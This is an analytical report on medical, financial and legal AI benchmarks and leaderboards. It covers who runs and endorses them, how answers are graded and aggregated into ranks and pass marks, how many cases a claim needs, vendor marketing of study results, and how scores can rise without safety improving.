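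Developers either let the platform send questions to their model or download a set, run the model themselves and upload its responses. They can see the questions, but the laboratory keeps the correct answers on its own servers and draws a new selection of questions roughly every quarter. This is a sensible defence against memorisation, though a company that takes part often enough could collect many of the questions.

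Ding and colleagues are unusually open about wanting MedBench scores to influence purchases. Institutions that contribute cases and expertise receive evaluations they can use for "internal model selection, procurement, and quality assurance." The paper also suggests that hospital managers, medical boards or regulators could use MedBench to judge whether a model is ready for deployment. It states that regulatory stakeholders already use the platform as a reference, but it names none and cites no rule that depends on a score. It also cautions that better scores do not guarantee safety and that the real-world effect on risk needs prospective validation. A hospital that followed both pieces of advice would use MedBench to choose candidates and then run its own trial, but nothing in the arrangement requires the trial.

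Vendors have noticed the official connection. A promotional article in Huanqiu, a Chinese news outlet, said that the health company WeDoctor led the overall MedBench ranking and that the benchmark's tasks follow national guidance on health AI. The statement about the tasks is accurate, but readers could easily conclude that the national authorities had approved WeDoctor's model.

Some vendors may also help design these tests. In late 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association circulated a draft standard for testing medical language models. The drafting group included several leading hospitals, along with iFlytek's medical company and Ant Group, which both develop medical AI. Companies often help write industry standards because they know the technology, and association standards like this one are voluntary in China. Still, a buyer might want to know that companies helped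 design a test that would apply to their own products.

### What financial supervisors offer

The financial authorities of China, Singapore, Hong Kong and South Korea have taken an interest in testing AI, but none appears to publish a ranking of models.

China's central bank comes closest to setting an official test. In 2021 it issued a standard for evaluating AI algorithms in finance, JR/T 0221, which covers security, explainability, accuracy and performance. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory. It gives a bank or an outside assessor a procedure for examining a particular algorithm, so two banks could both follow it without learning whose system is better.

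The Monetary Authority of Singapore worked with banks and technology firms on Veritas, a set of methods and open-source software for checking whether a system meets the authority's principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. A bank can use the software for local validation, running it on its own credit-scoring model with its own customers' data. In November 2025 the authority proposed guidelines under which it would expect financial institutions to test and monitor their AI systems throughout their use.

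Hong Kong's banking supervisor lets banks try generative AI in a "sandbox," a controlled setting with computing power and feedback from officials. The first group, announced in December 2024, had ten banks with 15 proposed uses. The supervisor learns how each bank manages a particular application, but participating banks get no certificate for the underlying model.

South Korea's approach carries more risk of creating an approved list. Financial firms there have long had to keep their internal networks separate from the internet, which made outside AI services hard to use. The Financial Services Commission has granted exemptions case by case, each a legal permission for a named firm and service. In December 2024 it also announced a shared platform where experts would select open-source models suited to finance and firms could test them before installation. A small insurer without AI specialists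 might reasonably assume that someone had already checked any model on the platform, and might then check less itself, even though selection is not a licence.

Financial supervisors probably don't publish official rankings partly because they want banks to remain responsible for the models they use. If a bank lost money using the model a supervisor had ranked first, it could say it had followed the supervisor's advice. Health ministries face a similar risk with BODH or MedBench, but they also run or pay for much of the care, so they have a reason to compare products as buyers.

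### Endorsements in health and legal guidance

The World Health Organization (WHO) has endorsed a type of AI software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026, *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison of automated chest X-ray algorithms for tuberculosis*). WHO has also published a toolkit to help health programmes set the software's threshold from local data, because a score that suggests tuberculosis in one population may not in another. WHO's backing is substantial, but it still directs deployers towards local validation.

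ynet Global's *WHO highlights Clalit AI safety model as global healthcare benchmark* (2026) reports that WHO featured OPTICA, a 77-point framework from the Israeli health organisation Clalit for evaluating and deploying AI, among leading approaches. Such coverage can make a mention by WHO seem like more than it is. OPTICA is a benchmark only in the everyday sense of a good example, since it gives a health organisation points to check and does not rank models. PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026) reports that the Coalition for Health AI, a US nonprofit founded by clinicians, will help public health agencies evaluate generative AI.

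Legal benchmarks have even less official backing. No court, bar association or legal regulator appears to have endorsed an AI benchmark. In Formal Opinion 512, its July 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI, the American Bar Association tells lawyers to understand the tools they use and to verify the output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer could consult a benchmark when deciding how much to verify, but the opinion does not offer a score as a substitute for verification.

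In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law in May 2025. The firm uses AI to help businesses recover small debts through the courts. The regulator examined how the firm would check its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system may not propose case law, which language models are especially prone to inventing, and named solicitors remain accountable for what it produces. The authorisation covers only the firm, so another company using the same language model would have to apply for its own.

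### Private benchmarks in finance and law

Official bodies offer so little that a bank or law firm comparing models will mostly find private tests. FINOS, the Linux Foundation's organisation for open-source software in finance, supports one of the financial leaderboards, and its members include large banks. Vals AI, a US start-up, tests models and products for professional work.

| Benchmark | Who runs it | What it tests | Who can see the items |
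|---|---|---|---|
| Open FinLLM Leaderboard | Researchers, with support from FINOS and the model-sharing site Hugging Face | Financial text tasks, such as extracting facts, answering questions and forecasting | Mostly anyone, since it draws largely on public datasets |
| Finance Agent | Vals AI, with finance professionals | 537 research questions of the kind junior analysts answer from company filings | Anyone can see a sample; Vals AI keeps most of the rest private |
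| LegalBench | An academic group with 40 contributors | 162 tasks in legal reasoning, such as spotting issues and interpreting clauses | Anyone |
| Vals Legal AI Report | Vals AI, with law firms that supplied material | Commercial legal products on work such as summarising and answering questions about documents | Vals AI and its partners |

No regulator requires any of the four benchmarks. A bank or law firm could require one in a contract, but there is no well-documented case of this.

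LegalBench, a 2023 paper from a team led by Neel Guha at Stanford, says its aim was to find out which legal tasks a model could help with, not to judge whether computers should replace lawyers. A single average over its 162 tasks hides much of that information, because a model may be good at classifying contract clauses and bad at recalling a rule. A litigation firm would learn more from the few tasks closest to its own work than from the overall rank.

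The Vals Legal AI Report has the advantage of testing products that lawyers can buy instead of the general models underneath them. But vendors choose whether to take part, and in the first edition, in February 2025, they could also choose their tasks and withdraw before publication. LexisNexis, one of the largest legal research companies, withdrew. A buyer cannot tell whether a product is missing because it performed badly or because its maker objected to the method. NIST's face recognition programme was also voluntary, but Virginia's law gave vendors a strong reason to enter, and legal software companies have no comparable reason to take a test they expect to do badly on.

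### The MLCommons risk label

The private project closest to certification is the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, which covers all three sectors. MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, announced it in February 2026. The program builds on AILuminate, a safety benchmark that counts how often a language model gives unacceptable answers to hazardous prompts. The hazards include unqualified health, financial and legal advice, so part of the benchmark is directly relevant to regulated work. It does not test whether a model correctly reads a scan or calculates a bank's losses.

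The programme would let developers practise on private benchmarks and then take an official test. MLCommons also wants to condense the results into a risk label that non-specialists can use in company governance and purchasing. It argues that existing standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, do not specify what measurements would show that a particular model's risks are acceptable. This argument is reasonable, because a company can have excellent procedures and still deploy a poor model.

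A hospital's purchasing committee would probably find a label easier to use than a table of scores, but would also be more likely to read too much into it. The original AILuminate grades are partly relative. A model earns "good" if it produces roughly as many unacceptable answers as a set of reference models, so the grade depends on how safe those models were. A buyer could see "good" on a label without ever having heard of the reference models.

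The backers include Google and Microsoft, which sell AI systems that might be graded for such a label, and KPMG, which sells assurance services. Their involvement makes the programme more like the credit rating agencies than like NIST, but it does not prove bias, and MLCommons would struggle to build a credible industry test without the industry. A foundation set up by Singapore's government has also worked with MLCommons on its safety benchmarks, but no law attaches any benefit to the label.

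In February, MLCommons wrote that the programme "aims to" produce the label and invited companies to help shape the standards. In the same announcement, it told organisations they could begin referring to AILuminate benchmarks and risk labels when assessing vendors, although the programme had not yet settled what a label would certify.

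## How test answers become a score, a rank and a pass mark

Every label, rank or pass mark is based on hundreds or thousands of answers to test questions. The people who run a benchmark choose the cases, decide what counts as a good answer and grade the responses. They then weight and average the grades, rank the systems and sometimes set a minimum score. Each step makes the result easier to read but discards information a buyer might want.

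### Choosing cases and writing the answer key

A benchmark's mix of cases rarely matches that of a particular hospital. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that MedBench relies mainly on data from large hospitals and academic centres and does not yet reflect medically underserved regions. A rural clinic therefore can't tell from a MedBench score how well a model would do with its own patients.

A suite can also cover many kinds of work but test most of them with only one benchmark. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, describe a suite of 37 benchmarks covering 22 kinds of medical work, from planning treatment to assigning billing codes. Fifteen of the 22 have only one benchmark. If that benchmark happens to suit a particular model, the suite has no other test of the same work to offset the advantage.

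Somebody must then write the answer key. For MedBench, at least two health professionals create and label each item, and senior experts settle disagreements. The final key may not show that competent doctors disagreed. Keys also contain mistakes. Bedi and colleagues found that some reference summaries of radiology reports used facts from patients' records that the models were never given, although removing the faulty references did not change the rankings. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) note in *Medmarks*, another suite of medical benchmarks, that some new models have enough knowledge to correct poor reference answers.

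Open-ended answers need a rubric, which is a set of rules for awarding marks. MedBench's rubric for health questions runs from 0 to 5. An answer that seriously violates clinical safety gets 0, but one that matches most of the reference and "omits critical risk details" can get 3, the same mark as an answer with imprecise terminology. On a 100-point scale both would score 60, and a buyer could not tell which answer might have hurt someone. (NOHARM, a medical benchmark that grades advice by the severity of possible harm, tries to preserve this difference.)

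MedHELM's graders mark open-ended answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the score is usually the average of the three. An answer with 1 for accuracy and 5 for the other two would earn 3.7 out of 5. Clarity marks averaged between 4.7 and 5.0 whichever model did the grading, so clarity barely separates good systems from bad ones, though it usually makes up a third of the score.

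### Who grades the answers

Doctors' time is expensive, so language models now do much of the grading. MedBench uses a single model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. To check its grading, 1,000 licensed medical professionals graded a sample of about 20% of the items. On key tasks, their agreement with the model exceeded 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

MedHELM uses a jury made up of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all of which also appear in the ranking. This overlap is a limited problem, because none of the three came first, and other combinations of judges picked the same best and worst models on 12 of 13 datasets. There is weaker evidence that the jury grades as doctors do. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 between the clinicians themselves. An automatic measure of how closely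 an answer resembles the reference text reached 0.44 agreement with the clinicians. The comparison used only 56 answers from two of the benchmarks. Matching doctors who often disagree is a low standard, and the published score does not show how much they disagreed.

Warner and colleagues' software rejected correct multiple-choice answers because of their formatting, although such answers should be easier to mark. Even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when asked for a concise answer. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* describes a larger case. In February 2025 Hugging Face re-marked 3,751 submissions to its leaderboard after discovering that its software had rejected some correct mathematical answers. The average score on the maths test rose by 4.66 percentage points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking, although no model had changed.

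### What an average hides

Ding and colleagues average MedBench's task scores within five areas: language understanding, language generation, medical knowledge, complex reasoning, and safety and ethics. They then average the five area scores to get the overall score. Among base models, which are language models working without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 62.5 out of 100. Base models averaged 54.1 overall but only 18.4 on safety and ethics.

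Because safety counts for one fifth of the total, a model that scores 18.4 on safety can still reach 62.5 overall by averaging 73.5 in the other four areas. Raising the safety score by 20 points would add four points overall, as would raising each of the other four scores by five points. Equal weights imply a judgment that a given improvement in safety is worth exactly as much as the same improvement in writing.

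As with LegalBench, an overall score can hide which model suits a particular job. Warner and colleagues ranked Gemini 3 Pro Preview first on tasks with checkable answers, such as multiple-choice questions and medical calculations, but eighth of the 12 listed models on open-ended tasks. Open-ended tasks are closer to what the hospital's doctors would ask, so the committee could choose badly if it relied on the ranking for checkable tasks.

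*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) describes an extreme case of this problem on TabArena, a leaderboard for models that make predictions from tables of data. A hypothetical model could come first on more than half the datasets and still miss the top ten under four of the five main ways of combining results, because those four reward consistency and avoiding failure. Rewarding these qualities may be right for a general assistant but not for a specialist tool.

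### The model or the whole product

MedBench also tests agents built on the same base models, with added tools, memory and safety checks. The best agent scored 85.3 overall, and agents averaged 73.4 on safety, against 18.4 for the base models. The safety gap doesn't show how much safer the additions made the models, because the agents had their own 14 datasets, which Ding and colleagues say deliberately feature work that suits agents. The paper describes the safety tasks as the same, yet it lists separate safety tests for agents. The base models also had no tools and could write only 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. The rise in overall score from 62.5 to 85.3 therefore reflects both a better product and a different test.

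*What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence from a comparison of AI systems that write reviews of biomedical literature. Seven of the systems ran on the same language model and received the same reference lists, yet their scores ranged from 0.469 to 0.564. The difference came from the software around the model, so a ranking of language models alone could not have shown it.

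### Ranking by win rate

MedHELM ranks models by win rate. Bedi and colleagues compare every pair of models on each of its 37 benchmarks, and a model wins a comparison if it scores at least as high as the other. A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini tied for first among nine models, at 66%.

A win rate can be converted to an average rank with a formula from *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark: win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1) ÷ (number of models − 1). With nine models, a 66% win rate corresponds to an average rank of about 3.7, so even the joint winners placed close to fourth on average. Win rates also don't reflect the size of each win. DeepSeek R1's average score was 0.75 and last-placed Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 0.68, but their win rates were 66% and 23%.

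The ranking also depends on which other systems are included. In an invented example, system A beats system B on two of three tests and has the higher average score.

| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Win rate, A and B only | Win rate with C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 95 | 60 | 67% | 67% |
| B | 80 | 80 | 85 | 33% | 78% |
| C | 70 | 70 | 75 | – | 44% |
| D | 65 | 65 | 70 | – | 11% |

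Adding two mediocre systems moves B into first place, even though neither A nor B has changed, because B beats both of them on every test while A loses to both on the third. Scores from different dates are hard to compare for the same reason. Good Judgment (2026), a forecasting company, recorded GPT-5 leading the live MedHELM table in February 2026 with a score of 0.703. That does not show that GPT-5 did better than DeepSeek R1, whose 66% came from a comparison of the original nine models, which did not include GPT-5. A buyer should also check when the table last changed, because the software behind MedHELM entered maintenance mode in June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

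Another Stanford leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, switched to average scores in 2025, partly because a model's win rate depends on which other models it is compared with. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) found that average scores can be easier to rig. On one suite of 24 tasks, the developer of a typical model would have to train it on 13 of the tasks to take first place by average score, but on 22 to do so by win rate. Neither method is clearly better, and a publisher that picks one is partly choosing which distortion to accept.

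### How many cases a claim needs

Even with perfect grading, a test covers only a sample of the cases a system will meet. Suppose a system makes no severe errors in 100 independent cases. If its true rate of severe error were 3%, it would have a 97% chance of avoiding one in each case, but just under a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of avoiding them in all 100. A clean record therefore rules out rates above about 3% at the usual 95% confidence, but not lower ones. A system with a true rate of 1% would still make no severe errors on this test more than a third of the time.

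To show that the severe-error rate is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs enough cases that a system at exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of making no severe errors. That takes 2,995 cases with no severe errors, the smallest *n* for which 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times is at most 0.05. Dividing three by the error rate gives a close estimate of 3,000. If one severe error turns up, the tester needs about 4,700 cases in all to support the same claim.

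Comparing two systems is also demanding. Suppose one has a true error rate of 3% and the other 5%, and each faces its own set of cases:

1. The variance of a single case, a measure of how much chance affects the result, is the error rate times the success rate. That is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291 for one system and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the other, or 0.0766 together.
2. With *n* cases per system, the standard error of the measured gap (its typical chance variation) is the square root of 0.0766 ÷ *n*.
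3. By convention, the true gap should be 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 keep the risk of declaring a difference where none exists to 5%, and 0.84 give an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Statisticians call that chance the test's power.
4. Setting the gap of 0.02 equal to 2.8 standard errors gives *n* = 2.8² × 0.0766 ÷ 0.02², which is about 1,500 cases per system.

With only 100 cases each, the worse system would come out ahead nearly one time in five. Leaderboards usually separate systems better than this calculation suggests, because every system faces the same cases and all of them can fail the same hard case. If the worse system also failed every case the better one failed, about 400 shared cases would be enough. Bedi and colleagues use a paired calculation of this kind and report that MedHELM's score differences are statistically meaningful, but their formula averages over pairs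 of models, so it is weak evidence of whether two particular models near the top differ.

All these figures assume independent cases. A hundred questions based on variations of the same ten patients provide less information than questions about a hundred different patients. A larger sample from one hospital also does not show how a model would perform in another.

The top of a ranking can be more stable than the middle. *DashArena* (2026), which ranks eight models on building interactive data dashboards, repeatedly drew 100 of its 120 tasks at random and found the same top three every time. This test makes the ranking look somewhat more stable than it is, because any two samples share most of their tasks. With smaller samples, the models in the middle, which had close scores, kept changing places.

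### Publishing a range of ranks

One proposal is to print the range of places a system could plausibly occupy instead of a single rank. Han and colleagues adapt earlier statistical work on ranking, which others had applied to neighbourhoods and to countries' school results. They compare every pair of systems and accept an order only if the gap is larger than chance could readily explain, after allowing for the number of comparisons. A system's best plausible place is just below all the systems that clearly beat it, and its worst is just above all those it clearly beats. In a field of ten, a product that clearly loses to three systems and clearly beats two has a range of fourth to eighth.

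They applied this to literature-review agents on 50 tasks, once with a reference list supplied and once with each agent searching a shared collection of papers. In both main tables, every system had a range of possible ranks. With references supplied, the highest scorer, the researchers' own system SCRIBE, could have ranked first or second, and the agent with the fourth-highest score among published and commercial rivals could have ranked anywhere from fourth to twelfth. When the agents searched for papers themselves, SCRIBE could have ranked anywhere from first to seventh. The method can give a definite rank when the evidence is strong enough. In a narrower comparison of five published systems, one was clearly first.

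Ranges account only for chance, so Han and colleagues also rule out some comparisons before looking at the scores. Of the seven published systems they compared, only LiRA had received the bibliography of the human review it was supposed to match. A careful conventional analysis put LiRA first and found a winner in 14 of the 21 possible pairs. More test cases would have made LiRA's lead look more certain without making the comparison fairer. Han and colleagues rejected 11 pairs because the systems had different evidence or ran on different models, including half of the 14 pairs with an apparent winner.

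Even the rule on report length could change the winner. When the researchers cut all reports to a target length, AutoSurvey came third among the systems supplied with references. It was clearly first when its reports, which typically ran to about 250,000 words, were scored at full length.

A rank of "fourth to twelfth" means that the leaderboard cannot settle the choice between the products in that range, so a purchasing committee should decide on price, fit with existing records or a local trial. The committee may complain that such a range doesn't help it choose, and vendors near the top have an obvious reason to prefer a single number.

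### Setting the pass mark

A pass mark reduces the score to pass or fail, and chance matters most for systems whose true accuracy is close to the pass mark. Suppose a regulator requires 98% accuracy on a test of 300 cases, which allows six errors. A system with a true accuracy of 97% would pass about 20% of the time, while one with a true accuracy of 98% would fail about 39% of the time.

The regulator could instead demand 95% confidence that true accuracy is above 98%. A system could then make at most one error on 300 cases. Few unsuitable systems would pass, but a system with a true accuracy of 99% would fail about 80% of the time. Only a larger test can reduce both kinds of mistake. No test, however large, can show whether 98% is the right threshold, because that depends on what errors in 2% of cases would do to patients, borrowers or clients.

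## Why vendors compete for rank and why buyers rely on it

A hospital would need roughly 3,000 cases to be able to show that a product's severe-error rate is below 1 in 1,000. If a doctor took ten minutes to check each answer, the test would take about 500 hours, and the hospital would have to repeat it whenever the vendor changed the model. The hospital would also need an answer key. The medical benchmark NOHARM has only 100 underlying cases, but its marking scheme required 12,747 ratings from 29 physicians, according to *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025).

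Buying the tool and waiting for problems is a poor alternative. More than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions, such as failing to suggest a necessary test. An omission leaves little trace in the record, and if the patient gets worse, the illness looks like the cause.

A hospital that commissioned a thorough test would bear the whole cost, while every other hospital could use the result. Buyers therefore have reason to want a shared public test, and a leaderboard gives them one for free.

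A high rank also makes a purchase easier to defend. If a tool harms a patient, the manager who bought it can tell the board that Stanford and Harvard researchers ranked it first. That is easier than explaining how a careful local trial led the hospital to choose the sixth-ranked product. The rank can therefore protect the manager even if it poorly predicts how the tool will affect the hospital's patients.

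### What a vendor gains from a higher score

A small difference in score can move a vendor several places. ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* lists results from an earlier version of NOHARM. LiSA 1.0, from the medical information company AMBOSS, led with 62.3%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 59.9%. The systems in fourth to seventh place all scored between 58.1% and 58.3%, so a gain of a quarter of a percentage point would have moved the seventh into fourth.

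Other safety work is harder to turn into sales. Fortune (2026) describes a review layer in Ask, the AI assistant from the physicians' network Doximity, in which doctors check the assistant's answers against the cited sources. NOHARM does not grade citations, so these checks could raise Ask's score only by improving the advice itself. Doximity can tell buyers about its reviewers, but buyers would struggle to compare them with a rival's.

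The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). A principal (here the buyer) rewards an agent (the vendor) who divides effort between several tasks, but the principal can measure results on only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores, which could lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The risk of neglect depends largely on whether more work on one task makes work on the other harder.

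Suppose a vendor does *t* units of work on its benchmark score and *s* units on safety outside the test, at a total cost of ½*t*² + ½*s*² + ½*ts*. The last term makes the tasks compete, perhaps because they need the same engineers. Each unit of either kind earns the vendor 6 in repeat business and professional pride, and buyers who choose by rank add a bonus for score work. The vendor does more of each task until one more unit would cost as much as it earns:

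- For score work, *t* + ½*s* = 6 + bonus.
- For safety work, *s* + ½*t* = 6.

Finally, suppose patients gain 1 from each unit of score work and 3 from each unit of safety work.

| Bonus per unit of score work | Score work | Safety work outside the test | Total work | Benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

As the bonus rises, the vendor works harder and its score improves, but patients are worse off. Each extra unit of score work displaces half a unit of safety work, so patients gain 1 and lose 1.5. Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus contains the same comparison:

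bonus = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) ÷ (1 + *rσ*² × (*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a unit of score work and a unit of safety work. The *C* terms describe how the cost of each task rises with work on it or on the other, and *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the amount of safety work that a unit of score work displaces. *r* is how much the vendor dislikes risk, and *σ*² is how much the score varies by chance, so the bonus should be smaller when the test is noisier. In the example, the numerator is 1 − 3 × ½ = −½, so buyers should not reward the score at all. If safety work were worth only 1.5 per unit, the numerator would be positive and some bonus would help patients.

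The conclusion also changes if work on one task helps with the other. Better retrieval of medical guidelines might raise the score and also make errors outside the test easier to prevent, so a bonus would increase both kinds of work. A benchmark that covers more of what matters also leaves less safety work outside it, and NOHARM covers more than a set of exam questions does. Nobody appears to have measured how vendors divide their spending, so the model shows how competition for rank could harm patients but not how often it does. A single hospital can do little about the bonus, because it depends on how all the vendor's customers choose.

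### Three companies advertise one study

In February 2026, AMBOSS announced in *Ranked #1 in Stanford–Harvard NOHARM Study for clinical care safety* (2026) that LiSA 1.0 had placed first in a comparison of 31 systems. In a February copy of its German announcement, AMBOSS specified that the researchers had tested the US version. By August, the German page, now titled *AI Mode* (2026), no longer included this detail, which a German hospital would want to know.

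Wu and colleagues published a much revised version of the study in the summer. It included four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer: AMBOSS's LiSA, Doximity Ask, OpenEvidence and Glass Health. The researchers found no statistically significant differences among the four in how often their advice could cause severe harm. Three of the companies nevertheless advertised the study within two weeks. Doximity (2026) announced its result on 15 July, OpenEvidence (2026) followed on 20 July, and AMBOSS published *Independent benchmark* (2026) on 28 July.

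| Announcement | Claim | What the claim covers |
|---|---|---|
| AMBOSS, February | First of 31 systems | LiSA 1.0, on the earlier version of the test |
| Doximity, July | First among all AI systems evaluated | Ask, on what the company calls the "real-world clinical sample" |
| OpenEvidence, July | The AI resource that physicians most often chose for themselves | Doctors' choice of tool in a trial, with no claim about scores |
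| AMBOSS, July | "Ranks #1 again" | LiSA, with no version number, on a score combining correctness and completeness |

These claims can all be true, because Wu and colleagues report results for several prompts and sets of cases as well as a trial with doctors. The July finding of no significant difference concerned severe errors, so it does not directly contradict AMBOSS's July claim to the highest combined score, 86.15%. It also does not refute the company's February claim, which concerned an earlier test. But AMBOSS also advertised the lowest severe-error rate of any system, at 2.9%. The study measured that rate but could not reliably distinguish it from the rates of the other three clinical tools.

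A lack of significant differences does not prove that the four are equally safe, because the test has only 100 original cases. The other 1,000 are variants of these, though Fortune wrote of 1,100 real clinical cases. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 between results on versions of the same case. By the standard formula, 1,100 ÷ (1 + 10 × correlation), the whole set is about as informative as 116 to 183 independent cases.

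A hospital also may not get the product that earned the score. The main tests used an automated connection to each system, and the researchers had to ask the makers of clinical tools for access. They also tested some products by hand on the 100 original cases, and wherever they had both results, the hand-tested score was lower. The hand tests were slightly earlier, so later updates may explain part of the gap. One company said it was in the middle of an update and asked for a second attempt, and the researchers published both results. ARISE's public *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard* also depends on vendors' cooperation, since it invites developers to submit a connection for automatic testing.

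Vendors advertise ranks to investors as well as doctors. In its quarterly results, Doximity described Ask as the "top-performing U.S.-based model" in NOHARM. The qualifier "U.S.-based" excludes AMBOSS, which is German, from the comparison. Next to its benchmark result, Doximity stated that more than 150 health systems had "reviewed, approved, and deployed" its AI products. The approval came from customers, but a hurried reader could think a regulator was involved. AMBOSS advised institutions to demand independent safety benchmarks before adopting any clinical AI tool. The advice is sensible, but AMBOSS had just won such a benchmark and did not suggest that hospitals also run their own trial.

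A vendor can also choose which study to mention. Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, reports that a team at NYU Langone Health found in June that clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, did worse than general models. The maker of a general model would prefer to cite that result.

### Benchmarks written by competitors

Some vendors help write the tests on which they compete. Nine of the 38 people who signed Wang, Tang and colleagues' *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) work for Medlinker, a Chinese company whose medical model is MedGPT. The benchmark, CSEDB, has 2,069 open-ended clinical questions. MedGPT came first of six models, 15.3% ahead of the runner-up overall and 19.8% ahead on safety. Wang and colleagues say the benchmark provides a scientific basis for "regulatory approval." They also write that models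 scoring below 60% on MedQA, an exam-style test, are "generally considered unqualified for clinical assessment," but they don't name any authority that set this pass mark.

Medlinker could gain an advantage without dishonesty. Its staff helped design a test of good clinical advice, and they may have built MedGPT around the same ideas. A company also has less reason to investigate odd results that favour its product. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.06 out of 1 for recognising critical illness, while OpenAI's o3 scored 0.77 and MedGPT 0.98. A score that low for a capable general model might reflect a problem with the test settings more than ignorance of medicine. In the benchmark's favour, 32 specialist physicians developed and reviewed the questions, and Wang and colleagues published scores for all 30 criteria, which lets readers spot such oddities.

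OpenAI's HealthBench, from May 2025, has a similar conflict of interest, since OpenAI's o3 led the original results. But OpenAI released the questions and marking criteria, which makes the benchmark more credible because rivals can run the test themselves and outscore OpenAI. In August 2025 the Chinese developer Baichuan advertised that its M2 model had beaten OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on HealthBench.

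The companies' best argument for building tests is that few others can afford to. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians for HealthBench. Developers also know a great deal about how their models fail. NOHARM shows that academics can build a demanding test too, but Wu and colleagues call for government support and for collaboration between industry and universities. They also want safety evaluation to go beyond companies' internal benchmarks.

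Academic tests also have links to industry. Three of the NOHARM researchers disclose consulting work for Google or Google DeepMind, and the automatic grader used Google's Gemini models. There is little sign that these links helped Google. The clinical tools outscored the general models, and graders from Google and Anthropic both ranked OpenAI's models highest among the general models. AMBOSS says it did not fund the study or take part in its design or analysis.

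### Whether buyers choose by rank

*The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) states that companies choosing a model "often rely on these LLM ranking platforms." It cites four works, but at least three of them, by their own descriptions, examine how ranking methods behave, so they are not evidence of how companies buy.

Their interviews with eight computer science researchers are more informative. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards, and seven chose models mainly on the recommendation of colleagues. They generally distrusted rankings but still used them as a rough guide. None was buying for a hospital or bank, where mistakes are more serious and a committee may have to justify its choice. Such a committee might still hear of a rank from a colleague who had seen it.

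The NOHARM trial also gives some evidence about how individual doctors choose AI tools. In April 2026 the researchers let 101 physicians use any resource they liked on some of the cases. OpenEvidence says doctors used its product more than all other outside AI chatbots combined. AMBOSS had been advertising its first place for two months by then, so rank does not seem to have decided which chatbot they used. Familiarity may have mattered more, and so may price, since OpenEvidence is free for US clinicians.

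Hospital contracts are harder to interpret. Fortune reported in late July that more than 150 health systems held paid contracts that included Ask. Doximity had announced its NOHARM result only two weeks earlier, so it probably signed most of those contracts before it could advertise this rank.

A tender can show what a buyer intended to reward. In October 2025, Shanghai Pudong Hospital invited bids for a medical language model and related software to manage chronic disease, with a budget of 3 million yuan. The hospital scored bids out of 100 points, with 10 for price, 15 for the bidder's staff and none for benchmark rank. Bidders could earn up to two points for reviews of past projects by users or third parties and for "third-party technical recognition," which might include a test certificate. Clinical accuracy was not scored separately, and most of the points depended on written plans.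 However, the hospital would pay 40% of the price only after the system passed a first acceptance check, and the last 30% only after a final one. If those checks covered clinical accuracy, they would amount to local validation.

One tender cannot show how hospitals generally choose AI systems, and private banks and law firms rarely publish their scoring tables. Vendors expect a high rank to help them sell, but there is still little evidence that buyers in these sectors have dropped their own checks because a product ranks high.

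## How scores can rise without safety rising

A vendor can raise its score by making its system safer or only better at the test, and buyers see only the score. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in the 1970s, when he wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure becomes less reliable once people can gain by raising it, as vendors do when a high rank helps them sell.

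David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), distinguish four ways this can happen:

- Selection on noise: the top scorer among many systems is usually lucky as well as good, so it tends to do worse on the next test.
- Extrapolation beyond the tested range: among ordinary systems, those that suggest more tests and treatments may miss fewer important ones. A system that suggests 80 might score better still, but no doctor would read to the end.
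- Broken causal links: careful systems may tend to tell patients when to come back. A vendor that adds this advice to every answer could raise its score without making the system any more careful.
- Deliberate gaming: someone who knows how the test works exploits it, for example by training a model on the questions.

Only deliberate gaming requires bad faith.

### Safety and test skill in one score

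In a simple model, a system's score is S = Q + T, where Q is its safety and T is skill that helps only on the test. In this model, Q and T are independent across the systems on a leaderboard, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

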